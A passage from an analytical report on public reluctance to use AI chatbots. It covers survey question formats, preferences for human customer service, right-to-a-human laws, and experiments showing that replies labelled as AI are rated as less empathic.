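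Researchers disagree about whether it is better to let people answer in their own words or choose from a list. An experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that answers in people's own words do, on balance, reflect their important concerns. But Kalton and Schuman mention indirect evidence that a well-made list sometimes classifies people more accurately. It makes sense to ask both ways and report both numbers.

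### Ticking boxes or answering yes and no

Pollsters can ask people to tick everything that applies on a list, or to answer yes or no to each item. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2006), in *Comparing Check-All and Forced-Choice Question Formats in Web Surveys*, compared the two formats 16 times in surveys of students at Washington State University. Students ticked an average of 4.1 items per list but said yes to 5.0 of the same items when they had to answer each one. They also spent about two and a half times as long on the yes-or-no versions, which seems more than the extra clicking would require.

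Haste seems to be one reason for the difference. Students who spent longer than average on a checklist ticked 5.6 items, compared with 3.7 for the rest. On eight of ten questions, the faster students were also more likely to tick an item when it was among the first three than when it was among the last three. Nield doesn't say whether Future shuffled its eleven answers.

Yes-or-no questions could have the opposite fault if people say yes just to be agreeable. Smyth and colleagues checked this by adding a "neutral" or "don't know" answer to two questions. If undecided students had been saying yes out of politeness, the share of yes answers should have fallen, but it didn't.

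Pew Research Center ran a larger test with 4,581 American adults, described in *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019). Pew randomly assigned people one of the two formats for questions about bad experiences. On average, the share reporting an experience was 8 percentage points higher with the yes-or-no format. For example, 19% said yes when asked whether a health insurer had denied them coverage, while 13% ticked it on a list. Few people would invent such a denial, so the higher figure is probably closer to the truth.

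An earlier Pew experiment, also described by Lau and Kennedy, is more relevant to the 31%. Pew asked people which statements described them well. When respondents could tick a box, 44% chose "Honor and duty are my core values", but 78% said yes when it was a yes-or-no question. The format seems to affect answers about vague attitudes, such as preferring human interaction, more than answers about events. If Future had asked a yes-or-no question, it might have reported a much higher figure even if people felt the same about AI.

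The size of the effect varies a lot. MeasuringU's *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats* reports differences of only 0.05% and 3.1% in the research firm's own two surveys, but 24% in another study. The order of the answers usually changes less than their shares. In Pew's test on bad experiences, the most and least common experiences were nearly the same in both formats. So human interaction's place near the top of Future's list is more reliable than the 31% figure, though it still depends on which other answers were offered.

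### Four new answers on Future's list

Future added four answers in 2026. Three drew between 24% and 31%, and the fourth, about the environment, drew 11%. The 2025 shares below are calculated from the relative changes Nield gives.

| Reason for avoiding AI | 2025 (reconstructed) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 32% | 32% |
| Happy without AI | 35% | 29% |
| Unaware of what AI can do | 19% | 19% |
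| Not interested in what AI could do | 17% | 17% |
| Technical complexity | 20% | 15% |
| Doubtful that AI is helpful | 18% | 14% |
| Philosophically opposed to AI | 13% | 10% |
| *Total for these seven* | *154%* | *136%* |
| Preference for human interaction | Not offered | 31% |
| Becoming too dependent on AI | Not offered | 26% |
| AI misrepresenting one's "voice" or personality | Not offered | 24% |
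| Environment and energy | Not offered | 11% |
| *Total for all answers* | *154%* | *228%* |

The average person gave about 1.5 reasons for avoiding AI in 2025 and 2.3 in 2026. The longer list of answers in 2026 is a much simpler explanation for this increase than people finding 50% more reasons within a year. This comparison assumes that Future asked the same kind of people in both years and didn't remove any answers in 2026.

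Some people may have moved from an old answer to a new one. In 2025, no answer exactly fit a person who avoided chatbots because they liked dealing with people, and the nearest was probably "happy without AI". In 2026 the same person could choose "human interaction" instead. The old answer's share would then fall and the new answer would gain a share, even though the person's opinion hadn't changed. Somebody whose philosophical objection was really about energy use could also now say so directly.

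Kalton and Schuman describe a related effect in opinion questions. When pollsters added a middle position between two sides, the share choosing it rose by 10 to 20 points in one series of experiments and by 15 to 49 points in another. Respondents could give only one answer, so any gain for the middle position meant fewer replies for the other answers. On Future's list, people could choose several answers, and mostly they added new ones without dropping old ones. The four new answers together drew 92 points, while the old ones lost 18. Even if every lost tick went to a new answer, that would account for only about a fifth of the new ticks.

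Switching to the new answers doesn't explain the whole pattern either. The share put off by technical complexity fell by about five points, and none of the new answers is much like it. Perhaps chatbots had become more familiar, or people stopped after ticking two or three boxes and reached fewer of the old ones. The fall in "happy without AI" could also be chance, depending on how many people answered the question. If about 1,000 did in each year, *z* is about 3.1, but if only non-users did, it is about 1.6, which isn't unusual by chance.

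Nield suggests the fall could mean that many people had discovered they were happy chatting to AI every day. That is hard to reconcile with the survey's other results, in which heavy use fell and the share of non-users rose. The fall could also have come from people choosing a different answer, without becoming any happier to chat to AI.

Academic surveys have had similar problems. A political scientist writing for Good Authority wanted to compare American attitudes to immigration in 2016 and 2020, but the Cooperative Election Survey had changed its question in between. Future could have avoided the problem by giving half its 2026 respondents the old list.

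### Whether the reasons are causes

People can sincerely give a reason that has little effect on what they do. One way to check is to ask what they would do if the problem went away. F-Secure asked the 280 non-users in its survey whether they would use AI chatbots with a strong security guarantee, and 51.4% said they still would not.

F-Secure also compared people who gave distrust but not lack of need as a reason with people who gave lack of need but not distrust. Of the 73 who distrusted chatbots, 70% would stay away despite the guarantee, compared with 51% of the 72 who saw no need for them. Because the groups are so small, the gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 34 points. The result is still strange if we take the reasons literally, since a guarantee addresses distrust but doesn't give anyone a use for a chatbot. Yet a third of those who saw no need said the guarantee would make them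 more likely to use one.

"I don't trust them" could refer to wrong answers or to the companies, and a promise about security wouldn't fix either. A better test would look only at the 45 or so people who named scams and the 33 who named stored conversations, since a guarantee should matter most to them. People can also say yes to a hypothetical product without committing to use it.

Many people evidently care about data privacy and scams without avoiding chatbots because of them. When F-Secure asked people why they stayed away, only 11.8% cited stored conversations, but when it asked the same people which features they wanted, 45% said one that would stop chatbots storing or sharing their data. For scams, the figures were 16.1% and 46.1%.

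We can also check whether people who do use AI have the same complaint. Kemp's *AI in the Workplace* reports a February 2026 Gallup survey of 23,717 American employees. In workplaces that provide AI tools, Gallup compared employees who never use them with those who use them infrequently.

| Concern about using AI at work | Never use it | Use it infrequently |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer current way of working | 46% | 36% |
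| Data privacy, security and compliance | 43% | 38% |
| Ethically opposed | 43% | 25% |
| Don't believe AI can help with their work | 39% | 22% |

Privacy concerns are common in both groups, so they can't explain much of the difference by themselves. Ethical opposition and doubts about usefulness differ more between the groups, although people may also adopt these views after deciding not to use AI. The privacy and ethical concerns closely resemble the top reasons in the King's College London survey.

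In F-Secure's survey, people who used chatbots had many complaints too, and 83.9% of those who used them at least weekly were concerned about two or more issues. Future could run the same check on human interaction by asking chatbot users about it as well. If heavy users and non-users chose it equally often, it would be a common preference but a poor explanation for avoiding AI.

### A better question about preferring humans

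Schuman and Presser recommended comparing open and closed versions whenever researchers develop a new question about values, according to a passage quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*. For a preference for human interaction, a good questionnaire could go in this order:

1. Ask everyone how often they use chatbots now and whether they used to use them more.
2. Ask for the main reason they don't use chatbots, or don't use them more, and let them answer in their own words before they see any list.
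3. Show the possible reasons in random order, with a separate answer for each, such as "Yes, this is a reason for me" or "No, this is not a reason for me".
4. Ask which reason matters most.
5. Ask about the last time they could choose between a chatbot and a person, which they chose, and whether they would have chosen differently if the person had taken longer to reach.

The third step should split "human interaction" into several items. A person might enjoy conversation, trust human judgement more, want someone to be responsible for a mistake, or worry that AI is replacing friendships. These reasons could lead to different behaviour. Each item should also contain only one idea. Inflection's item combined more than one, so people could tick it because they found AI overhyped, even if they hadn't thought about human connection.

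To measure the effect of the new answers, Future could randomly give half its respondents the list of seven answers and the other half the list of eleven. If the longer list lowers "happy without AI" from 35% to 29%, a survey with about 940 people per version would have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. The two groups together would be nearly twice the size of the 2026 sample.

Interviewing the same people again six months later would test whether the reasons they gave predict what they do. If users who had named human interaction as a reason were then more likely to have cut down on AI than similar users who hadn't, the preference would look much more like a cause.

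## Wanting a human in customer service and public services

Someone who opens ChatGPT has chosen to use a chatbot and can close it at any time. Customers who contact a bank or an airline usually get whatever the company has set up, and many companies set up a chatbot because it costs less than staff. These customers have a problem that often only the company can solve, by issuing a refund or unlocking an account, so if they don't want the chatbot, they have to find a way to reach a person.

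*Every customer should have the right to reach a human* (Elliott, 2026) describes how Amy Pollick tried to reach a person after hackers emptied her PayPal account. An automated assistant told her that it couldn't process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes", and the same offer appeared again, word for word. She got the offer four times and never reached anybody.

### Three surveys by interested companies

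TechRadar's *70% of people are sick of talking to AI* reported a survey by Okta, which sells software that controls who can log in to companies' systems. In the survey, 70% of consumers preferred interacting with humans and 16% preferred AI agents. The reasons given included that a human understood their needs better (64%) and frustration with AI agents (38%). TechRadar doesn't give the number of respondents, the dates or the exact question.

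Okta reports the differences between groups as ratios, which look more dramatic than the corresponding shares. If *r* people prefer humans for every person who prefers AI, then *r*/(*r* + 1) of those with a preference prefer humans.

| Group | People preferring humans for each one preferring AI | Share choosing humans, among those with a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Baby boomers | 41.5 | 98% |
| Generation X | 9.8 | 91% |
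| Millennials | 3.2 | 76% |
| Generation Z | 2.3 | 70% |
| United States | 4.2 | 81% |
| Japan | 3.4 | 77% |
| India | 1.1 | 52% |
| All respondents | 4.4 | 81% |

The ratio of people who prefer humans to people who prefer AI is 18 times as high among baby boomers as among Generation Z, but the share who prefer humans is only 1.4 times as large. Most young people with a preference still chose humans, although they use AI more than older people. India is the exception, with an almost even split between humans and AI.

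AnswerConnect, which sells human call answering to businesses, commissioned the polling firm OnePoll to survey 2,000 US adults in October 2025. The survey found that 79% would rather speak to a real person than AI when contacting a business, rising to 84% for law firms and 86% for healthcare. It also found that 87% had at some point asked for a person instead of an AI or chatbot. AnswerConnect says "73% of those" had asked several times and 14% once, but these must be shares of all respondents, because they add up to 87%.

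The 70% and 79% are more than double Future's 31%, mainly because the surveys asked different questions. Okta and AnswerConnect asked whether people preferred a person or AI, while Future asked why they avoided AI. Okta and AnswerConnect also don't seem to have mentioned a queue or a higher price in their headline questions, so respondents could choose a person without having to accept either.

Parloa has the opposite commercial interest. It sells AI agents for customer service, and complaints about bad chatbots help it sell better ones. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that more than half of the 1,001 US adults in Parloa's study try to get round a company's chatbot. Of those, 43.9% had shouted "human" or "person" down the phone, or at least 22% of all respondents. More than half would give an automated system only three minutes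 before walking away.

The headline on that article has the same fault as TechRadar's headline about refuseniks. Parloa asked people what would make them leave a company, and the article doesn't give the number of customers who had left.

### Benefits, courts and the right to appeal

Independent polling shows that people also want humans involved in official decisions. NatCen, a British research organisation, surveyed 3,513 UK adults from a probability panel in October and November 2024 for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Its report, *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, found that 65% would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human, and 61% if they could find out how it made those decisions. People may therefore want an appeal largely so that they can understand and challenge the decision.

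Someone can want a right of appeal and still accept AI making the first decision. When NatCen asked people to weigh accurate decisions against explainable ones, nearly a third wanted humans to make the decisions and explain them.

Concern about AI that assesses eligibility for welfare rose from 44% in 2022/23 to 59%, the sharpest rise for any use in the survey. But only 18% of adults had heard of this use, so few of those concerned can have been reacting to a bad experience with it.

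In the United States, a Johns Hopkins University survey found that over 70% of respondents want the option of a human in settings such as medicine, courts, schools and benefits offices. According to WDBO's *Hate AI support?* (2026), this was consistent across political parties and among people who view AI positively, so wanting a human at the benefits office does not reliably indicate that someone rejects the technology. The radio station's report gives no sample size.

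A benefits claimant has reasons to want a human even if the software is more accurate. Claimants can't go to another benefits office the way an unhappy shopper can go to another shop. An official may also have the power to make an exception, and can be held accountable for a mistake.

### A human, or a solution?

People who ask for a human may specifically want a person, because they value the contact or want someone to take responsibility. Or they may only want the problem solved and expect a human to be better at it.

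Parloa's study offers some support for the second explanation. About 85% of respondents said they were very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times in ten. If everyone answered both this question and the one about getting round bots, at least 35% try to get round today's bots but would probably accept one that reliable. Only 13.6% trusted AI to handle a complex request now.

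But people can easily say yes to a hypothetical product that nearly always works. The question, as Tangermann reports it, also didn't offer a human who solved as many problems. The most common reason Okta found for preferring humans, that they understand people's needs better, fits both explanations, because being understood is pleasant and also helps customers get things like refunds.

Better tests would change one thing at a time:

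| Test | Expected result if people want a solution | Expected result if people want a human as such |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfully tell customers that the bot and the staff solve equally many problems, then let them choose | Most choose whichever is quicker | Many still choose a person |
| Give customers identical help, but tell half of them that it came from AI | Ratings barely differ once the problem is solved | Ratings are lower with the AI label |
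| Make the queue for a person longer | People switch when the bot saves time on average | Some keep waiting |

In the third test, we can work out when a customer who cares only about time should try the bot first. Suppose the bot takes *b* minutes and solves a share *p* of problems, and that queuing for a person and talking to them takes *h* minutes. Going straight to the person takes *h*. Starting with the bot takes, on average,

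*b* + (1 − *p*)*h*

which is less than *h* whenever *p* is greater than *b*/*h*. With five minutes for the bot, a ten-minute queue and an eight-minute conversation, the bot is worth trying if it solves more than 28% of problems. If a person answers at once, it has to solve more than 63%. So a customer could sensibly skip a bot that solves half of all problems when there is no queue and use the same bot when there is one.

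Stated preferences change a lot with waiting time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 594 consumers by the businessman Ori Faran's company, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Most of them would not wait long, though. Of that group, 12% would wait more than five minutes and another 16% would wait eleven minutes or longer, which is about 10% and 13% of all respondents. Roughly one person in eight would therefore wait through an eleven-minute queue for a human, if people do what they say.

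Dada, Hathaway and Kagan (2026), in *Customer Service Operations*, surveyed customers about being passed from one agent to another. Customers strongly disliked "cold" transfers, where the next agent knows nothing about the problem, and preferred a proper handover even when it meant a longer wait. Chatbots often can't provide one, so customers who have already lost time with the bot have to start again. People who have been through this a few times have a good reason, unrelated to human warmth, to ask for a person immediately.

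### When AI answers instead of staff

An experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba comes closer to separating the two explanations, because it measured both ratings and whether people had to come back. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 680,676 customer service chats from August 2024 on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace. Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. One group answered every chat themselves, while the other supervised an AI agent that answered standard queries, and took over from it when necessary.

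On those standard queries, the AI lowered customers' ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who contacted Taobao again about the same issue within a week rose by 2.3 percentage points, which chance could explain. But when Wang and colleagues analysed the data by hour instead of by day, the rise was statistically significant, so the AI may have solved slightly fewer problems.

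They then matched the AI's chats with similar ones that workers had handled alone:

| How the chat went | AI chats | Difference in rating | Difference in repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished it alone | 3,874 | −0.86 | −0.6 points (could be chance) |
| Software called in the worker because the query was too hard | 4,879 | −0.01 (could be chance) | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| The worker decided to step in | 1,362 | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |
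| Software called in the worker because the customer was frustrated | 954 | −0.93 | +6.0 points |

The first row is hard to explain if people only want a solution. Customers who dealt with the AI were no more likely to come back than those who dealt with a worker, and their chats were about half as long, yet they gave much lower ratings. The row also excludes chats in which software detected frustration, so it should show the AI at its best. Wang and colleagues think the AI's style of communication is the likely cause of the lower ratings.

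The second row suggests that starting with AI doesn't by itself put people off. When a worker took over because the query was too hard, customers were as satisfied as if they had talked to a worker from the beginning. Software often detected a customer's frustration too late, and the workers who then took over also made less effort.

These ratings are limited evidence, for several reasons. Only about one customer in six left a rating. Someone who gives up in disgust doesn't contact the company again, so a lack of repeat contacts doesn't always mean the problem was solved. Alibaba also assigned customers to the AI without giving them a choice. If some didn't realise it was AI, their low ratings reflected how it wrote, and better-written replies might have pleased them. AI has also improved greatly since August 2024.

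### Telling customers that it's a bot

Sales experiments can test whether people's dislike of bots affects what they buy. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) summarises a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals. Customers who didn't know they were dealing with a chatbot bought as often as those who dealt with proficient workers. When customers were told before the conversation that they were dealing with a bot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%.

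The disclosure didn't change what the bot could do, so customers were reacting to the label. But we can't tell from the sales figures whether they disliked buying from a machine or assumed it would be bad at the job. Telling some customers how well the bot performed would have helped separate the two explanations.

By contrast, Tannenbaum's own experiment, run from May to September 2026 on 20 websites with staffed live chat, found that an AI sales agent did about as well as human staff. It randomly showed visitors either the site's staff or the agent, Javo, which introduced itself as an AI shopping assistant. Among visitors who joined a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo and 11.20% of those who talked to staff went on to buy, book or become a promising sales lead. Each conversation with Javo cost 1.8% as much as one with staff.

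Tannenbaum works for the company that makes Javo, and the comparison is limited because it counts only people who joined the chat. Suppose 10 of every 100 visitors would talk to staff but only 6 would talk to a bot, because the other four want a human. The buying rate among those who talked could still be identical. A count of purchases among all visitors would include those four.

The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of disclosing that Javo is a bot, since it had no version that concealed this. Customers may have become less wary since 2019 as bots have improved and become more familiar. But people may also mind a bot less when choosing a sofa than when renewing a loan, and much less than when their money has disappeared.

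Customers will use AI when no person is available to help. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes an experiment with 44,614 shoppers who asked for help before buying something online in September and October 2023. Some got an AI agent, and others got an automatic message that customer service was unavailable. Tannenbaum reports that the AI raised sales by 16.3%. A small shop that can't afford staff at midnight more often has to choose between AI and no help than between AI and a person.

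People probably try to avoid bots largely because they expect them to fail. The Taobao ratings suggest this isn't the only reason, because customers were less satisfied even when the AI had apparently solved the problem.

### Companies that brought staff back

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, is the best-known case of a company returning to human customer service. According to *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants …* (Bussewitz, 2026), it began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025, and its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that it had relied too heavily on an AI chatbot to cut costs. This shows that Klarna's management thought it needed more people, but not whether customers objected to AI itself or to poor service.

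Such reversals are nicknamed the "AI boomerang", but many have nothing to do with customers. Bussewitz also mentions Ford, which hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) reports that, in some studies, roughly a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had either rehired some of them or regretted the decision. The share that rehired anyone must be smaller, unless every company with regrets also rehired workers.

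Most customer service departments had no AI job cuts to reverse. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey of 275 service leaders by the research firm Gartner, in which only 21% said their organisations had reduced the number of human agents because of AI. Those organisations cut their workforce by 16.7% on average. If the others cut nobody, the average reduction across all the organisations was about 3.5%.

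### Laws that give a right to reach a human

California has gone furthest. Its governor signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026, and like most California laws passed that year, it should take effect on 1 January 2027. According to the full text in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), a business with more than $500 million in annual revenue must let customers ask for a person during business hours. It must make a "good faith effort" to connect them within 15 minutes or give them an appointment within one business day. It may not pass off a customer service chatbot as human.

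The 15-minute limit is longer than most people in Faran's survey said they would wait, so many customers may still settle for the bot. Enforcement is also fairly weak, because only public prosecutors can bring a case and the maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. The law exempts hospitals when they communicate about care, appointments or bills, although AnswerConnect found the strongest preference for a person in healthcare. It also exempts services that offer a free version.

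The Communications Workers of America, a trade union with an obvious interest in protecting human jobs, sponsored the bill. Banking and technology groups opposed it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee said of chatbots that "everybody hates them", which isn't true, since 16% of respondents in Okta's survey preferred AI agents. A March draft had required companies to connect customers within five minutes. *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026), from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, called the draft's time limits too rigid. The final version is much looser.

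California had already passed a narrower law in October 2025. If automation can't resolve a food delivery complaint, the platform must promptly connect the customer to a person, Restaurant Dive reported. New York City has proposed rules that would require businesses to offer a simple way to reach a human, according to *Alexei Klestoff on Proposed NYC Customer Service Chatbot Law* (Davy, 2026).

The United States has no such national rule. In August 2024 the White House promised that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau would start writing one to let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the bureau never proposed it. In 2025 two senators introduced a bill that would let customers ask for a transfer to a call centre in the United States.

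*EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot* (Wilson, 2026) reported in July that Ireland's Department of Finance was implementing new EU rules on asking for human help. The headline may be too broad, since a finance ministry's involvement suggests the rules mainly concern financial services.

Other laws give people a right to have a human review a decision, which is different from a right to talk to a human. The EU's data protection law has included a right to human intervention in important automated decisions since 2018. From January 2027, Colorado will let people request a review by a trained person who can overturn an algorithm's decision. California bars health insurers from refusing care based on an algorithm alone, and from 2027 Georgia will require a human to approve such refusals.

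Elliott points out that these laws cover decisions legislators consider significant, such as those about credit, housing, jobs, insurance and healthcare. They don't cover getting $125 back from a hacked PayPal account.

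## Talking to a chatbot or to a person: comfort, company and loneliness

TechRadar's article took the 31% to mean that people are "seeking out flesh-and-blood relationships". Future's survey didn't measure that, because neither of the questions Nield reported was about friends, family or time spent with other people.

The headline would fit someone who had used a chatbot for company or comfort, cut back, and then spent more time with people. There is decent evidence on how many people use chatbots this way and why a reply from a person feels different, but very little on whether people who cut back then spend more time with others.

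### How many people use chatbots for comfort or company

In the United States, 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice in February 2026 and 4% used them for companionship, according to Pew Research Center. Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support. But 80% of chatbot users never used them for emotional support, and 92% never did for companionship. People who use ChatGPT only for tasks such as spreadsheets don't lose any company when they stop, so they don't need to replace it with time with friends.

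British figures vary more. *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the communications regulator Ofcom, reports a survey of 7,533 people in which 12% of AI users, and 19% of those aged 25 to 34, used AI for conversation. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), a University of Oxford survey of 2,002 adults, found that 31% of people who used chatbots at least weekly used them at least occasionally for personal and emotional support.

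The largest number comes from the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which classed 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". These people had used a chatbot in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes. The most common purpose was to amuse or entertain themselves, at 66% of the group. Only 20% had used AI for company when they felt lonely.

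The surveys look more alike when their shares have a common base, so the last column below multiplies each share by the size of the group that answered.

| Survey | What people used AI for | Share of the group asked | Rough share of all adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Emotional support or advice | 20% of chatbot users | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | Companionship | 8% of chatbot users | 4% |
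| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Advice on personal matters | 38% of companion users | 10% |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | Company when lonely | 20% of companion users | 5% |
| Ofcom | Conversation | 12% of AI users | 6% |
| Enock and Margetts | Personal and emotional support | 31% of weekly users | 21% |
| Enock and Margetts | Deep and meaningful conversation | 25% of weekly users | 17% |
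| Enock and Margetts | Role-play | 14% of weekly users | 10% |

The two American surveys both found that about one adult in ten uses chatbots for personal advice or support, and about one in twenty for company. The Oxford figures differ, probably because of who answered. Enock and Margetts recruited people through Prolific, and 93% of them had used a chatbot, whereas Ofcom found that 54% of British adults use AI tools. The Oxford survey also counted as "support" asking for help with important decisions, which could include choosing a mortgage.

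Teenagers may use AI for company much more than adults do. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 52% of Americans aged 13 to 17 regularly used AI as a conversation partner.

### Easier to talk to, but seldom the first choice

A Polish survey seems to contradict TechRadar. The Humanites Institute's *One in three people chooses AI* (2026) reports that 30% of 1,050 people aged 18 to 64 found it easier to discuss their problems with AI than with people close to them. The share was 36% among those under 30.

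The press release's title goes beyond the survey answers, as TechRadar's does, but in the opposite direction. Respondents said that talking to AI was easier, and the title describes them as choosing it. The release also says that "an increasing number" of people confide in AI, but gives no earlier figure. The institute campaigns to strengthen relationships at home and at work, so an alarming number helps its cause.

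The percentage of people who preferred human interaction in one survey was nearly the same as the percentage who found AI easier in another. Both results can be true, because someone might find it easier to admit a debt to a chatbot than to a sister, who could bring it up later, and still want the sister's company.

The American survey of companion users shows this combination in one group of people. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 39% had told AI things they would not tell other people, and 39% agreed that AI understood them better than most people. But when asked whether they would rather talk with AI or with friends and family, 59% chose friends and family, 27% valued both similarly and 11% chose AI. That 11% is about 3% of all American adults online. The 1,000 respondents already used AI socially or for fun, so they should have been more open to choosing it than the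 general public.

Many of them weren't very attached to it either. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 36% would not miss it at all, 40% would miss it a bit and 24% would miss it a lot.

In the Oxford survey, 90% of British adults trusted friends and family at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 78% for experts, 48% for online search and 38% for chatbots. Each person rated only two of the six subjects, so these figures come from roughly 670 people, but the gap between friends and chatbots is far too large to be due to chance.

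But "would you rather" questions, like those in the customer service surveys, present a person as available. In a written answer to *The Rise of AI Companions*, one respondent called AI "an entity with no schedule conflicts".

### The same reply under two labels

As in customer service, people may want to talk to a human for its own sake, or only because they expect better help. Psychologists have separated these two reasons by giving people the same kind of reply and changing only who they believe wrote it.

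*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments, nine studies with 6,282 people in total. In the first, the researchers told each participant that their partner was either an AI or another participant. Participants described a recent emotional experience, then waited 60 seconds, supposedly while their partner wrote a reply. AI actually wrote every reply. Participants then rated how empathic the reply was.

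Those who thought a human had written to them gave higher ratings. Researchers usually express such a gap as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the two average ratings divided by their typical spread (the standard deviation):

*d* = (average with human label − average with AI label) / standard deviation

In that first study of 725 people, *d* was 0.34. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a random person from the human-label group would give a higher rating than a random person from the AI-label group about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the label made no difference. The effect is real but fairly small, and many people who got a reply labelled as AI still found it empathic.

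Zhao (2025), a Stanford doctoral student, repeated the study with a newer AI model in *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*. Zhao recruited 348 people and kept 272 after checks on attention and on the replies. The effect was 0.47, but with a sample of this size the true effect could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7, so the result doesn't show that people have become more hostile to AI.

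*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis and colleagues, 2024) found a similar result for medical advice. About 1,050 people rated advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human working with AI. They found the "human" advice more empathic than the "AI" advice (*d* = 0.27), and they rated the advice with the joint label as low as the "AI" advice. A doctor who admits to getting help from AI might therefore seem no warmer than one who has AI write the whole reply.

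| Experiment | What people rated | People in the comparison | Advantage of the human label (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin and colleagues, first study | Empathy of a reply to their own experience | 725 | 0.34 |
| Zhao | The same, with a newer model | 272 | 0.47 |
| Reis and colleagues | Empathy of medical advice | 700 | 0.27 |
| Festor and colleagues, first experiment, AI-written texts | Quality of advice on a break-up | 486 | about 0.23 |

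The last figure comes from the reported averages. Festor and colleagues did not count the label effect as significant, because their result of 3.8% missed the strict 1% threshold they had set instead of the usual 5%. Their conclusion that evidence for a bias against AI was "limited" is fair for their data, but the effect was similar in size to the one in the medical study.

It was small, perhaps because their participants judged advice to somebody else about an imaginary break-up, while those in the study by Rubin and colleagues had just described something that happened to them. People probably care less about who is speaking when the words aren't meant for them.

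The experiments also suggest that people think AI lacks shared feeling and care. In the medical study, the label changed how empathic and reliable the advice seemed, but not how easy it was to understand. Zhao found a clear gap for sharing the person's feelings and for caring about them, and a smaller gap, which could be chance, for understanding them. Rubin and colleagues likewise found that most of the effect came from replies that emphasised shared feeling and care.

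Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) point to the same explanation. People see AI as unable to feel or care, and feeling and caring are what make support effective. When a friend writes "I'm so sorry", you learn that somebody is sorry, which you don't learn from the same words written by a chatbot, even if they are kind and well chosen.

### When the label is missing

Readers often rate AI's replies higher than people's when they don't know who wrote them. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes a study of medical questions from an online forum. Health professionals compared doctors' answers with AI's without knowing which was which. They preferred AI's answers in 78.6% of 585 cases and also judged them more empathic.

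The first experiment by Festor and colleagues included a group that got no information about authorship. Participants read advice from a set of 100 texts, half by people and half by GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, and rated their satisfaction with it from 1 to 5:

| Who really wrote the advice | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

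Without a label, people rated both kinds of text almost exactly as they did when they thought a human had written them. So the AI label seems to lower ratings, while the human label hardly raises them.

However, the researchers had picked texts that earlier readers found especially human. Participants who saw no label probably assumed that a person was writing, but they might have recognized stiffer prose as AI-written.

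Festor and colleagues also removed 288 of the 931 participants for failing to recall what the instructions had said about authorship. That left 218 people in the human-label group, 268 in the AI-label group and only 155 in the group with no label. If the groups started out about equal, the unlabelled group lost about half its members, more than either of the other groups, and those who remained may have been unusually attentive.

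In the table, GPT-4's advice scored 0.49 points higher than people's when both were labelled as human, but labelling it as AI lowered its score by 0.22 points. With both labelled correctly, GPT-4's advice would still be 0.27 points ahead (3.91 against 3.64).

Yin and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, found the same two effects among people who had described a difficult situation of their own. The researchers varied the real author and the label separately. AI's messages made people feel more heard than human messages did, partly because they offered emotional support and few practical suggestions. But people felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects cancelled out when the labels were accurate, and people felt equally heard by AI and humans.

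Live conversation may be less favourable to AI. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, found that AI created more closeness than human partners did, but only when it was labelled as human. Chatbots rarely are in ordinary life, so results that depend on the false label are weak evidence of what people get from ChatGPT.

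AI also doesn't do better than people at every kind of writing. In another study that Festor and colleagues summarise, readers found stories by people more empathic than stories by AI, whoever they thought the author was. The human competition in these experiments is also often weak, because an online volunteer writing to a stranger for a small fee has less to say than a long-time friend would.

### Choosing a person over a better reply

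In most label experiments, the researchers decide who gets which reply, but Wenger and colleagues let people choose and always told them truthfully who wrote it. In their first study, 152 people imagined 20 painful situations, such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and read a reply from that source.

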